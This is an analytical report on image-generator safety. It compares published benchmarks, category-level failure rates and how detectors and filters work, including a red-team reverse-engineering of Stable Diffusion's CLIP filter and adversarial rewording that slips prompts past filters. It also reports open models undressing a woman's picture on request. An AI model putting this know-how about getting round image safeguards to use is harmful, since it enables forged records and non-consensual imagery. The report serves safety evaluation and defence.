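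Human raters also disagree about which images are unsafe. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.786 for two annotators who labeled 400 images as safe or unsafe. Kharlapenko and colleagues used a three-point scale and found values of 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, but only 0.24 for hateful images and 0.37 for graphic violence. In those last two categories, part of the difference between two published failure rates may come from the raters' views of what counts as a violation.

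## Are generators safer in regulated categories than elsewhere?

Generators are safer in some regulated categories, but not all. The large hosted services let few explicit sexual images through, and OpenAI's results suggest that heavy blocking is a major reason. But generators readily draw forged records, which are illegal to use in most countries, and several popular open models will undress a person in a photograph on request. The claim that generators are safer in regulated categories comes from the January 2026 safety report, whose scores are too inconsistent to settle it.

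### Three tests that are hard to compare

Ma and colleagues gave Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 a benchmark test, an adversarial test and a compliance test. The benchmark test used 315 openly harmful prompts from T2ISafety, a public collection whose eight categories include violence, hate, sexual content and intellectual property. The adversarial test used prompts from two published attack methods, and the compliance test used prompts based on China's Interim Measures. Both generators scored higher on the compliance test than on the other two, which appears to be the main basis for the claim that generators are safer in regulated categories.

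The table gives the published safe rates, along with a recalculation that counts every refusal as safe.

| Test | Nano Banana Pro, published | Nano Banana Pro, refusals counted as safe | Seedream 4.5, published | Seedream 4.5, refusals counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 60.00% | 60.0% | 47.94% | 47.9% |
| Adversarial (worst case) | 54.00% | 72.3% | 19.67% | 61.7% |
| Compliance | 65.59% | 72.0% | 57.53% | 67.5% |

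The recalculation is necessary because "safe" means different things in different tests. In the benchmark, Ma and colleagues count both refusals and harmless images as safe. In the other two tests, the refused, harmful and safe shares add up to 100%, so "safe" covers only the harmless images. For example, under the stronger of the two attacks, Seedream refused 58 of 100 nudity prompts and drew 30 harmless images and 12 harmful ones. Its published safe rate is 30%, although 88 of the prompts produced nothing harmful.

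Counting refusals the same way throughout shrinks the gap between the two generators on adversarial prompts from 34 points to 11. It also makes both generators look safer against adversarial prompts than against the benchmark's plain prompts, which is unlikely to reflect real robustness. The adversarial test covers only nudity, violence and hate, and disguising a prompt often removes some of the prohibited content, so the adversarial prompts may have been less likely to produce a harmful image.

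Nano Banana Pro's published scores fall from 60% on the benchmark to 54% on the adversarial test, then rise to 65.59% for compliance, so they are not the "monotonic improvement" that Ma and colleagues describe. The recalculated scores do not quite fit that description either.

The compliance advantage is about 6 points for Nano Banana Pro and 10 for Seedream in the published scores, and about 12 and 20 points after the recalculation. Even the larger figures are weak evidence that regulation makes the difference, because the two tests use different prompts. The team used a text filter to keep only explicitly harmful prompts in the benchmark, while the compliance prompts describe risks more indirectly. Indirect requests are easier to interpret in a harmless way, so a generator might score better on them without being any better aligned.

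The two tests also use different judges. A model built for T2ISafety judged the benchmark images, while Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, judged the compliance images, and people reviewed the cases it rated borderline. The benchmark also includes sexual content, illegal activities and intellectual property, so it is not an unregulated control group.

Even the benchmark scores are uncertain. The leaderboard gives the two image generators 60.00% and 47.94%, but the discussion of the results gives 52% and 40%. The project page for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, an edition that covers a seventh model, also gives the lower pair and repeats the generators' adversarial and compliance scores unchanged. The leaderboard figures match 189 and 151 of 315 prompts, so they probably weight every prompt equally, while the lower pair probably weights every category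 equally. For Nano Banana Pro, the two benchmark scores differ by 8 points, more than its published compliance advantage.

Ma and colleagues plot refused, unsafe and safe results as separate parts of each bar in their benchmark chart, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of "safe" that includes refusals. If the benchmark score leaves refusals out, adding to it the roughly 21% of prompts that each generator refused would eliminate Nano Banana Pro's compliance advantage, whichever of its two benchmark scores is right.

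### Comparing categories within a test

Comparisons between categories in the same test are more informative because the generator and judge stay the same. In the benchmark, safe rates reached 75% for intellectual property and 62.5% for public figures, while unsafe rates exceeded 76% for disturbing images and 69% for violence. If the categories are about equal in size, each has around 40 prompts, and a score of 75% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 13 points. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap between intellectual property and violence.

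This pattern supports the claim, since copyright law restricts copying a cartoon character while most countries allow a picture of a bloody battle. However, Ma and colleagues list intellectual property among the more fundamental failures in their compliance test, where both generators often drew prohibited images. Intellectual property is therefore a strength in one test and a weakness in the other, so the choice of prompts may matter more than whether the subject is regulated.

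Results for sexual content are more consistent. Refusal rates for sexual prompts reached 52% in the benchmark, compared with an average of about 21%, although some unsafe images still got through. In the compliance test, both generators reliably suppressed explicit nudity but often drew graphic self-harm or bloodshed. All three belong to the same main category, violent and sexually explicit content, so a single score for that category hides the difference.

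The adversarial test allows a direct comparison of nudity, violence and hate. The next table shows the results under the stronger attack, with 100 prompts per category and one image requested per prompt. A different model, Grok 4 Fast, scored the images for toxicity, and a score above 0.5 counted as harmful.

| Category | Generator | Refused | Harmless image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
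| Nudity | Nano Banana Pro | 2% | 73% | 25% |
| Nudity | Seedream 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| Violence and gore | Nano Banana Pro | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| Violence and gore | Seedream 4.5 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Hate | Nano Banana Pro | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| Hate | Seedream 4.5 | 11% | 5% | 84% |

Nano Banana Pro did no better on nudity than on violence. Seedream did slightly better on nudity, but a difference of seven images in 100 could easily be chance. Seedream failed much more often on hate, which counts against the claim that generators are safer in regulated categories, because the Chinese rules that apply to its developer, ByteDance, prohibit ethnic hatred. However, the version that Ma and colleagues tested through the programming interface may have had different filters from the one in ByteDance's Chinese apps, so this result does not show how well the company complies in China.

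Nano Banana Pro did better on hate, though not as well as the safety report's discussion implies. Ma and colleagues write that it "consistently refuses" requests for hate symbols and racially charged imagery, but in their table it refused 53% of the hate prompts under the weaker attack and 43% under the stronger one. The stronger attack produced 33 harmful images.

On nudity prompts, Nano Banana Pro rarely refused and usually drew something harmless, while Seedream refused more than half the time. About 26% of the images Nano Banana Pro produced were harmful, compared with 29% of Seedream's. Seedream's lower overall failure rate for nudity therefore came from its refusals.

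These results depend heavily on the attack, so a category with few harmful images under one attack may not be well protected against another. Under the weaker attack, harmful images made up 2% to 4% of Nano Banana Pro's results in each category. For Seedream, the share was 4% for nudity, 16% for violence and 23% for hate.

### OpenAI's results by category

OpenAI also reports results by category for its adversarial test of Images 2.5, and it grades every category with the same system. The table shows the outcomes for Sunburst and, for comparison, the failure rates for Images 2.0.

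| Category | Sunburst: safe image | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: prohibited image shown | Images 2.0: prohibited image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
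| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

The failure rate for sexual images is low, but so are the rates for hate, violence and politics. These rates give no evidence that sexual content, the most heavily regulated of these subjects, is safer than violence, which is usually lawful. Wrongdoing is the clearest outlier. OpenAI does not define this category in detail, but it presumably includes help with crimes, so legal restrictions would not explain its failure rate either.

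The ranking of categories by failure rate also differs between models. Extremism had the highest failure rate with Images 2.0 and the lowest with Sunburst. Sexual prompts failed slightly more often than violent ones with Images 2.0 but slightly less often with Sunburst. With Flare, the second model in the 2.5 release, the rates were 1.04% for sexual content, 1.93% for violence and 3.27% for wrongdoing. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in failure rate between Images 2.0 and either 2.5 model in any category.

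Much of this instability comes from small numbers of prompts and failures. The system card gives no prompt counts by category, but the percentages are consistent with one failure in 193 sexual prompts, three in 467 violent ones, one in 282 political ones and seven in 245 for wrongdoing. The difference in failure rates between sexual content and wrongdoing falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The perfect score for extremism is consistent with only 39 prompts, and a system with a true failure rate of 2% would have about a 45% chance of passing all of them.

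OpenAI's stack blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and 16.3% of violent ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Only 10.4% of sexual prompts produced a safe image, compared with 83.1% of violent prompts. Protection against sexual images therefore depends much more on blocking, so a fault in the monitor could have much worse consequences for sexual prompts than for violent ones.

The table doesn't show how often the generator would fail without blocking, because some of the blocked requests may never have reached it. That failure rate could be anywhere between 0.52% and 89.6% for sexual content and between 0.64% and 16.9% for violence. The low figures assume that none of the blocked prompts would have produced a prohibited image, and the high figures assume that all of them would have. The generator's own safety alignment might therefore be much worse for sexual content than for violence,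 or about the same.

The sexual prompts may also have been more explicit than the violent ones, or the filters may have been more likely to block anything sexual. Deciding between these explanations would require results for each layer in each category. OpenAI measured the prompt and image layers separately when it tested Images 2.0, but only for all categories combined.

OpenAI's categories do not match the legal rules. The "sexual" category does not separate invented adults from real people who never consented. Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people fall under "other", along with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests that include an image. That category's failure rate is 1.64%, about three times the rate for sexual content, but the table gives no separate figure for depictions of real people. OpenAI runs additional evaluations for higher-risk categories involving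 minors, but the card does not include the results.

### Images that are harmful because of their use

Most of these categories describe what an image depicts. Functional visual harm comes from what an image, such as a forged record, enables, and many existing tests barely cover it. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators with 669 prompts for such images. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children unsafe advice about medicine. It contains no blood or nudity, but a child who followed the advice could be hurt.

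The prompts cover five functions: helping someone carry out a harmful act, fabricating evidence, imitating a digital interface, borrowing the authority of an institution or profession, and presenting harmful content persuasively. They also cover ten subjects, from chemical hazards to identity forgery. Language-model agents wrote 750 candidates, and five people independently reviewed each one that passed an automated check. At least four had to agree that the request had a clear harmful objective, fitted its labels and made sense. The prompts therefore contained some evidence of harmful purpose, though a filter may not detect an objective as easily as a trained reviewer does.

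The generators refused only 2.45% of the prompts on average. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%, while Wan 2.7 Image refused 0.45%. A generator could accept a prompt but replace the harmful material with something harmless, so Zhu and colleagues also scored the images. Three AI judges rated each image from 1 to 5 on how fully it realised the requested harm. The average across the generators was 4.46, and 94.6% of the images from GPT Image 2 scored above 4.

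People rated 300 of the images to check the automated judges. The human and automated scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.94, and the average error was at most 0.35 points. The automated scores therefore seem to be a fair measure of what raters see in the images, but they do not measure whether a forged record would deceive a bank or whether anyone would follow a dangerous diagram. Five raters also compared 100 images with text versions of the same content. They judged the images more useful for all five harmful functions, with the largest gaps for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces.

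A generator can also get a low harm score because it is bad at drawing what the prompt asks for. Wan 2.7 Image refused least often, but only 16.6% of its images scored above 4 for realised harm, the lowest share in the test. It also followed the prompts least faithfully. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a generator's average faithfulness to the prompt and its average harm score. The correlation is partly built into the measures, because a more faithful response to a harmful request will usually be more harmful. It still suggests that generators with weak safeguards will become more dangerous as they get better at text and layout.

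The images are also hard to detect after generation. Zhu and colleagues gave several detectors 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful, along with 200 harmless controls of the same kinds. Given only the image, the dedicated safety detectors found between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful images. One of them, Llama Guard 4, found 14.6% this way and 43% when it was also given the prompt, which suggests that much of the evidence of harm was in the prompt.

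General models did better with suitable instructions. GPT-5.4 found 62.6% of the harmful images when it applied a general safety policy. It found 90.8% when the researchers had it check, for each of the five functions that organise their benchmark, whether the image contained relevant content, whether the harm was substantial and whether the presentation supported it. Neither method flagged any of the 200 controls, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The researchers designed the better method around the same five functions, so it may do less well on other harmful images. These tests did not measure the private monitors that OpenAI or Google use.

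FVH-Bench has no matched set of prompts for overtly harmful images, so it does not directly show that generators treat functional harm more leniently than obvious harm. Two of its generators also appear in the January report by Ma and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. Nano Banana Pro refused about 21% of the openly harmful prompts in that report's benchmark test, 6.4% of its compliance prompts and 2.5% of the prompts in FVH-Bench. Seedream 4.5 refused about 21%, 10% and 1.9% of the same three sets. The tests were run at different times with prompts of differing difficulty, but the drop is similar for both generators.

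If "regulated" means restricted by law, the FVH-Bench results count against the claim that generators are safer in regulated categories. Requests for forged identity documents and false evidence for fraud met almost no resistance in the benchmark, although producing either is illegal in most countries, and often more clearly so than drawing a violent scene.

Different measures may explain why the results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's table, which gives Images 2.0 a failure rate of only 2.45% for wrongdoing. OpenAI counts violations of its own policy among prompts that it wrote, while Zhu and colleagues score support for a harmful purpose. A fake notice could be highly useful to a fraudster and still not be graded as a violation. The access route may also matter, because ChatGPT's language-model checks do not necessarily apply when a developer calls the generator directly.

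### Who installs the protection

All the generators in the January report and OpenAI's table belong to hosted services. Results for open models can be very different, even for sexual images. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the watchdog AI Forensics, describes a test of image-editing tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site also hosts Spaces, applications that let people use models in a web browser. AI Forensics took the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant in its image-editing category on 25 June 2026 and identified the models they used.

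The researchers gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a woman and asked it to undress her, using one plain request and no adversarial techniques. Seven of the top nine models complied. The request gave no special reason to trust it, and nothing in the picture indicated that the woman was invented, so the models would presumably have treated a photograph of a real woman the same way.

This test covered only nine highly ranked models, so it does not give a failure rate for open models in general. In their full report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) describe their overview as non-exhaustive and draw no legal conclusions. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the result in a letter to Hugging Face, published on 30 July, and questioned what the company was doing to protect women and children. In August, AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically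 tests whether Spaces can make such images, which suggests that Hugging Face could run such tests too.

Han and colleagues (2026) examined open text-to-image models in *Open Models, Open Risks* and identified a high-risk group. Some of these models openly advertised sexual or otherwise unsafe content, but others looked harmless until systematic testing showed that they would produce unsafe images. A user or host therefore cannot rely on a model's description to decide whether it needs a filter.

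Laws and company rules both prohibit non-consensual intimate images, but these prohibitions protect people only if someone installs a safeguard. When an open model runs in a Hugging Face Space, the model's developer, the application's builder and Hugging Face could each add one, or leave it to the others.

Hosted services do not always do better. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, Grok still hosted these deepfakes after xAI had promised changes. Several competing services blocked the problematic prompts. Google's Gemini rejected one request but eventually generated an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Because xAI controls its own service, it could have applied the same kinds of checks as its competitors.

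### What a fair comparison would require

The claim that generators are safer in regulated categories is most credible for explicit nudity on hosted services that invest in filtering. It is much less credible for regulated categories as a whole, which also include forged documents, hateful images and political material that only some countries ban. Even for nudity, the evidence concerns the images that reach users and shows little about what the generator would produce without its filters.

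A fair test would pair regulated and unregulated requests that people had matched for explicitness and difficulty, and give them to the same generator in the same week. It would use one judge, report that judge's errors for each category, and record which layer stopped each request. It would also need many more prompts than any of these studies used. Distinguishing a true failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1% with 80% reliability would take about 4,700 prompts in each category, while OpenAI's test appears to have had 193 for sexual content.

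## Why is protection uneven across categories?

There are four likely reasons why a generator's safeguards stop some kinds of prohibited picture better than others. Developers may build detectors mainly for subjects that carry legal and reputational risk. Subjects with a stable appearance are easier to detect than those whose harm depends on context. A detector tends to cover only the categories in its training data, and safeguards for different categories can weaken one another in the same generator. Experiments on open models demonstrate the effects of training data and interference. The evidence on context is good but less direct, and the claim about developers' motives is an inference from what they built.

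### Stable Diffusion's first filter

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with an undocumented output classifier that had been added to the code three days earlier. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the published code to work out what the classifier did.

The filter uses CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI that give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. The filter converts the finished image into an embedding and compares it, by cosine similarity, with 17 stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for its concept, the filter blacks out the image. Three more embeddings represent "special care" concepts. If the image resembles one of them, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes it more likely to block the image.

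The code contained the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran lists of candidate words through CLIP and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex. The three special care concepts all describe children, but detecting a child only made the thresholds for sexual content stricter. Because no concept covered violence or gore, the filter let such images through even when the victim was a child.

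Similarity to a concept is also a crude test of whether an image breaks a rule. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit but none of Joe Biden, apparently because CLIP places pictures of Trump close to one of the sexual concepts.

### From fixed lists to written policies

Other early detectors had similar gaps. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors, including Stable Diffusion's filter, on about 10,000 labelled images, some from the web and some computer-generated. Four of the five covered sexual content, but only two covered violence.

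The study also tested three vision-language models, which can take a written instruction along with the picture and so cover any category someone can describe. Developers have since trained such models specifically as safety detectors. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), many of these still have a fixed set of categories, with nine in LlavaGuard and six in Google's ShieldGemma. Operators can exempt a LlavaGuard category or adjust its rules, but they cannot add a new one.

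The newest detectors check each image against the operator's current policy. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes one that checks content against each written rule and reports which rule it breaks. Such a detector can in principle cover violence as soon as someone writes a rule about it, but on a test in which the rules changed from case to case, SingGuard's detector was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for a general vision-language model.

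### Did legal and reputational risk set the priorities?

The Stable Diffusion filter shows that its developers targeted sexual content. It does not show why. The special care concepts suggest a concern about sexual images of children, which are illegal in most countries, and a technical obstacle is an unlikely explanation for the absence of violence. Q16, another detector built on CLIP, covers violence and scored 0.648 for it in *UnsafeBench*. (The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe images that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1.)

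But the developers may have reused an existing list for convenience. The same sexual concepts appear in a code repository from LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets. When Rando and colleagues contacted the people responsible for the filter, they said they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content, which doesn't explain why those concepts were chosen.

Tests of generators without external filters show a similar emphasis. Zhang and colleagues gave eight open generators the prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two images was risky. PixArt-alpha produced explicit pornography for 20.8% of the relevant prompts, while the other seven did so for 70.7% to 97.6%. Its rates for weapons (92.8%) and blood (91.2%) were much higher. The researchers noticed that its images were often less explicit than the prompts and inferred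 that the developers had deliberately suppressed pornography. They saw milder signs of this in two other generators and concluded that developers prioritise suppressing pornography over addressing other risks. However, a training set that happened to contain little nudity could produce the same pattern, and the study did not examine how the generators were trained.

Legal risk also predicts some outcomes badly, as the forged records in FVH-Bench showed. Hate is a less clear exception. OpenAI ranked it the highest priority in its DALL·E content policy, according to Qu and colleagues, but OpenAI's GPT-4V scored only 0.423 on hateful images, compared with 0.847 on sexual ones.

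GPT-4V's errors on hate were mostly false alarms. It missed 14.4% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones that the team had collected with hate-related searches. Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. GPT-4V's lower miss rate is what one might expect if its developer cared about the category, but it had trouble distinguishing hateful images from harmless ones on similar subjects. A developer that cares about a category can make its detector more cautious, but that does not make the detector more accurate.

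### Opposite blind spots

T2I-RiskyPrompt shows most clearly how a detector's training affects what it finds. Zhang and colleagues gathered 12,251 prompts from existing datasets, the web and GPT-4o, rewrote them for clarity and removed near-duplicates. They ran the prompts through two generators and kept only those whose images showed the intended prohibited element, which left 6,432 prompts and 20,792 risky images. People labelled each prompt with one or more of the benchmark's 14 subcategories and wrote down the visible details that made its images risky.

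The table shows the share of risky images that three detectors recognised in some of these subcategories. The NSFW detector is the classifier called NSFW-I in the benchmark's filter tests. Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a general vision-language model with about 3 billion weights. The researchers tested it with two kinds of instruction.

| Subcategory | Q16 | NSFW detector | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, given a category definition | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, given concrete visual reasons |
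|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 10.5% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Weapons and conflicts | 79.2% | 2.6% | 77.2% | 96.2% |
| Bloody content | 88.5% | 2.2% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Terrifying content | 94.8% | 1.9% | 97.7% | 92.2% |
| Illegal trade | 21.4% | 22.7% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Other illegal content | 29.5% | 3.9% | 8.2% | 89.9% |
| Logos | 0.2% | 0.3% | 63.6% | 95.2% |
| Political figures | 32.8% | 0.1% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
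| Average of all 14 | 47.9% | 17.1% | 71.0% | 91.8% |

Q16 and the NSFW detector both analyse images with CLIP, but they have almost opposite blind spots, mainly because they were trained to recognise different things. Q16 learned from photographs labelled for moral content, which covered harm and degradation but not sexual content as such. The NSFW detector learned from web images labelled for sexual content. A test that used only one of them would miss most of the violations that the other is trained to detect.

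Piao and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They wrote five safety policies, ranging from one that permits everything to one that forbids even a kiss, and had people label the same 62 pairs of images under each. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the policy. The researchers then trained copies of one vision-language model under different policies and tested each copy on all five.

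Training a copy of the model under the second-strictest policy raised its F1 score on that policy from 70.9 to 73.7 (out of 100), but lowered its score on the strictest policy from 70.3 to 58.4. Another copy, trained under the most permissive policy, saw only "safe" labels in training and called every image safe under the other four policies too. The copies started from the same model, so the training must have caused the differences. However, the test set is small, and the most permissive policy is an artificial extreme.

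The same problem affects finished products. QwenGuard-7B, a specialised safety detector, scored 84.6 on the benchmark that accompanied its training data but 43.6 on *UnsafeBench*. A detector trained on the same data by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct judgments instead of having the model imitate sample answers, scored 71.8 on the first benchmark and 62.4 on *UnsafeBench*. So a detector's blind spots depend on both its training data and how closely the training method ties it to that data.

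Even within one category, a detector does better on pictures that resemble its training set. In Qu and colleagues' test of sexual images, the NSFW detector, trained on real photographs, scored 0.783 on images from the web and 0.678 on computer-generated ones. A detector trained on computer-generated images scored 0.692 on web images and 0.815 on computer-generated ones. Developers who protect a new generator with an older detector trained on photographs may therefore get weaker protection than they would expect from its published scores.

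### Subjects without a stable appearance

Even with better coverage in the training data, some categories would be harder to detect than others. At the seaside resort, a detector could learn to recognise toy kites from a few thousand examples. If the resort forbade only kites flown without a permit, the detector would have little to learn from, because permitted and forbidden kites look the same.

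The definitions in T2I-RiskyPrompt differ in a similar way. "Bloody content" means a picture with blood in it, while "illegal trade" means the unauthorised transport or sale of restricted goods, and a picture rarely shows whether a sale was authorised. Six general vision-language models given only the category definitions recognised 88% to 95% of the bloody images but 2% to 5% of the illegal-trade ones.

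Results improved greatly when Zhang and colleagues replaced the definition with the visual reasons that people had written down, such as a concealed exchange of cash. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 2.4% to 86.0% on illegal trade, and from 71.0% to 91.8% on average across all 14 subcategories. It could evidently detect the relevant details but did not connect them with the abstract category. The researchers attribute this to the models' own safety training, which covers familiar subjects such as pornography and blood but not illegal trade. If so, this is another effect of training data, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the difficulty of the category itself.

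The 91.8% also overstates what a working filter could achieve. For each image, the model received the reasons people had written for that image's prompt, so it only had to check whether they applied. A filter inspecting a new image would not have those reasons. The figure also appears to cover only risky images, in which case it gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every image would have scored 100%. Concrete reasons also did not help every model with every subject. The 7-billion-parameter version of the same model improved on average, but its recognition of explicit pornography fell from 91.4% to 60.4%.

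Zhang and colleagues also argue that subjects with many different appearances are harder to suppress inside the generator, and give copyrighted cartoon characters as an example. Their results support this only in part. SPEED, a concept erasure method, reduced the share of prompts that produced a recognisable politician from 91.4% to 20.1%, but the share for cartoon characters rose slightly, from 82.6% to 85.4%. The benchmark's keyword lists include 202 politicians and 198 characters, so the number of subjects can't explain the gap. One drawn character may vary more from picture to picture than one politician's face does, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this.

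Context can also come from the policy. Piao and colleagues gave QwenGuard an image of a revolver in a museum-like display, under a policy that explicitly permitted historical and educational images of guns. The detector identified the gun correctly but still classified the image as unsafe. In other cases the relevant context is the user's request. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of assistants that handle images and text, cites earlier research in which models struggled to judge an image and a request together even when they classified each one correctly alone. That work did not cover image generators, but FVH-Bench reports a similar result for generated images. Llama Guard 4 detected far more of the harmful ones when it also had the prompt.

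People have trouble with context too. The raters in *RISE* agreed much less about hateful images than about nudity, and a detector trained on such labels will inherit their inconsistency.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Adding violence to the list of things an image generator's safeguards suppress can make its protection against sexual content much worse. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Safety Collides*, a study of safety guidance, and called the problem harmful conflict.

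For each category, the program compares the noise estimate from the category's keywords, N(h), with the estimate from no prompt, N(0). The difference, N(h) − N(0), points towards the prohibited content, so the safeguard pushes the picture in the opposite direction. Existing methods usually combine the keywords for every category into one list and derive a single push from it. This works well only if the categories need pushes in similar directions.

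A small example in two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Suppose the best push away from category A is (1, 0) and the best push away from category B is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have a length of 1. Their average is (0.2, 0.4), and the amount of that average that acts along each original direction is:

along A: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2

along B: 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2

A picture drifting towards either category now gets only a fifth of the push that category's own safeguard would give it. Using only B's push on a picture drifting towards A would have an effect of −0.6 along A, moving the picture closer to the prohibited content. In general, the average of two pushes of length 1 keeps (1 + c) ÷ 2 of each, where c is their cosine similarity, so even two unrelated categories (c = 0) would halve each other's protection. Real guidance has thousands of dimensions and merges keywords instead of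 averaging finished pushes, so the example illustrates the geometry but does not predict the size of the effect.

Xiang and colleagues measure the effect with the category-wise directional retention ratio:

retention ratio for a category = (combined push · category's own push, scaled to length 1) ÷ length of the combined push

The dot stands for the multiplication used in the example. The ratio is 1 if the combined push points exactly the way the category requires, 0 if it is at right angles, and negative if it points the wrong way. It is the same as the cosine similarity between the two pushes. In the example, the combined push is about 0.447 long, so the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.447, or about 0.447, for both categories. This is higher than 0.2 because the ratio measures only direction and ignores the combined push's shorter length. For sexual prompts, the researchers found that the sexual category's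 ratio was notably low and that the ratios fluctuated from one step to the next.

They then measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced harmful images from 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts under different kinds of guidance.

| Guidance applied | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content only | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence only | 59.4% | 6.2% |
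| Hate only | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

With the same settings throughout, guidance against all seven categories removed about three quarters of the harmful images from violent prompts but only about a quarter from sexual ones. This reversed the usual pattern, in which protection is stronger against sexual content than against violent content.

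The supplement to *When Safety Collides* reports the same weakening with three different keyword lists and with SAFREE, a safeguard that alters the prompt's embedding instead of the picture. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, sexual prompts produced harmful images 7.8% of the time with sexual guidance alone and 18.2% with guidance for all categories. For violent prompts, the rate rose only from 22.8% to 24.0%.

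The evidence that a safeguard against one kind of harm can increase another is weaker. With hate guidance, the rate for sexual prompts rose from 67.2% to 72.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, or about 26 more prompts in 500, which could be chance. SAFREE showed a similar increase, but on Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly.

If conflict between categories weakens protection, steering away from only the most relevant category at each step should restore much of it. On one mixed set of prompts, this method cut the rate of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8%. On another set, the same method reduced harmful images by 61.2% for sexual content but by only 1.0% for harassment. Combining categories in one safeguard evidently weakens protection far more for some categories than for others.

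Concept erasure can also cause interference, the term *I-CARE* (2026) uses for damage to related concepts that a developer wanted to keep. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that some of this damage is inevitable because of how diffusion models learn. Both papers concern ordinary subjects, such as horses, so they support the argument about safety categories only by analogy.

Erasing one concept does not always interfere with erasing another. In one experiment in *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), removing nudity and Van Gogh's style together worked about as well as removing each one alone, though a measure of image quality got worse. The generator handled those two concepts in different blocks of its network. Churches and parachutes shared a block, and erasing them together lowered the erasure score for churches from 80 to 64 but barely changed the score for parachutes.

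These experiments all concern changes inside a generator. Separate filters do not cancel one another in the same way. If a service blocks an image when any filter flags it, adding another filter cannot undo a block, although each filter brings its own false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues combined four filters around Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of the explicit pornography prompts produced a risky image, even though Q16 alone had stopped few of them. Interference therefore better explains uneven protection in open models with built-in safeguards than in hosted services, where blocking provides much of the protection. It may still affect the generators behind those services.

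## Why does rewording a prohibited request change the outcome?

A prompt filter estimates whether the text asks for something prohibited, while the generator turns the same text into a picture. Rewording the prompt can therefore change the filter's result without changing the picture much. Developers can reduce this problem by checking the finished picture or by intervening inside the generator, but neither step eliminates it. Recent tests give conflicting results on whether the problem is worse in OpenAI's newer models.

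### Two functions of the same text

Let F be the set of prompts that the filter blocks, and let D be the set of prompts from which the generator would draw prohibited content. A perfect filter would make the two sets identical. In practice they only overlap, which leaves two kinds of error (the sign \ means "but not in"):

D \ F = prompts that pass the filter and produce a prohibited picture

F \ D = prompts that the filter blocks although the picture would have been harmless

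A safety failure is a prompt that produces a prohibited image and gets past the filter, while an over-refusal is a prompt that the filter blocks even though it wouldn't produce one. Suppose guests at a seaside resort could type only ten prompts, and four of them made the generator draw a forbidden toy kite. If the filter blocked five prompts, including three of those four, there would be one safety failure and two over-refusals. A guest who tried all ten prompts would find the failure.

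An adversarial prompt works if its wording gets it past the filter and the generator still draws the prohibited content. This is hard to do. In the JailbreakDiffBench tests, most of the prompts that passed both filters had lost the prohibited content.

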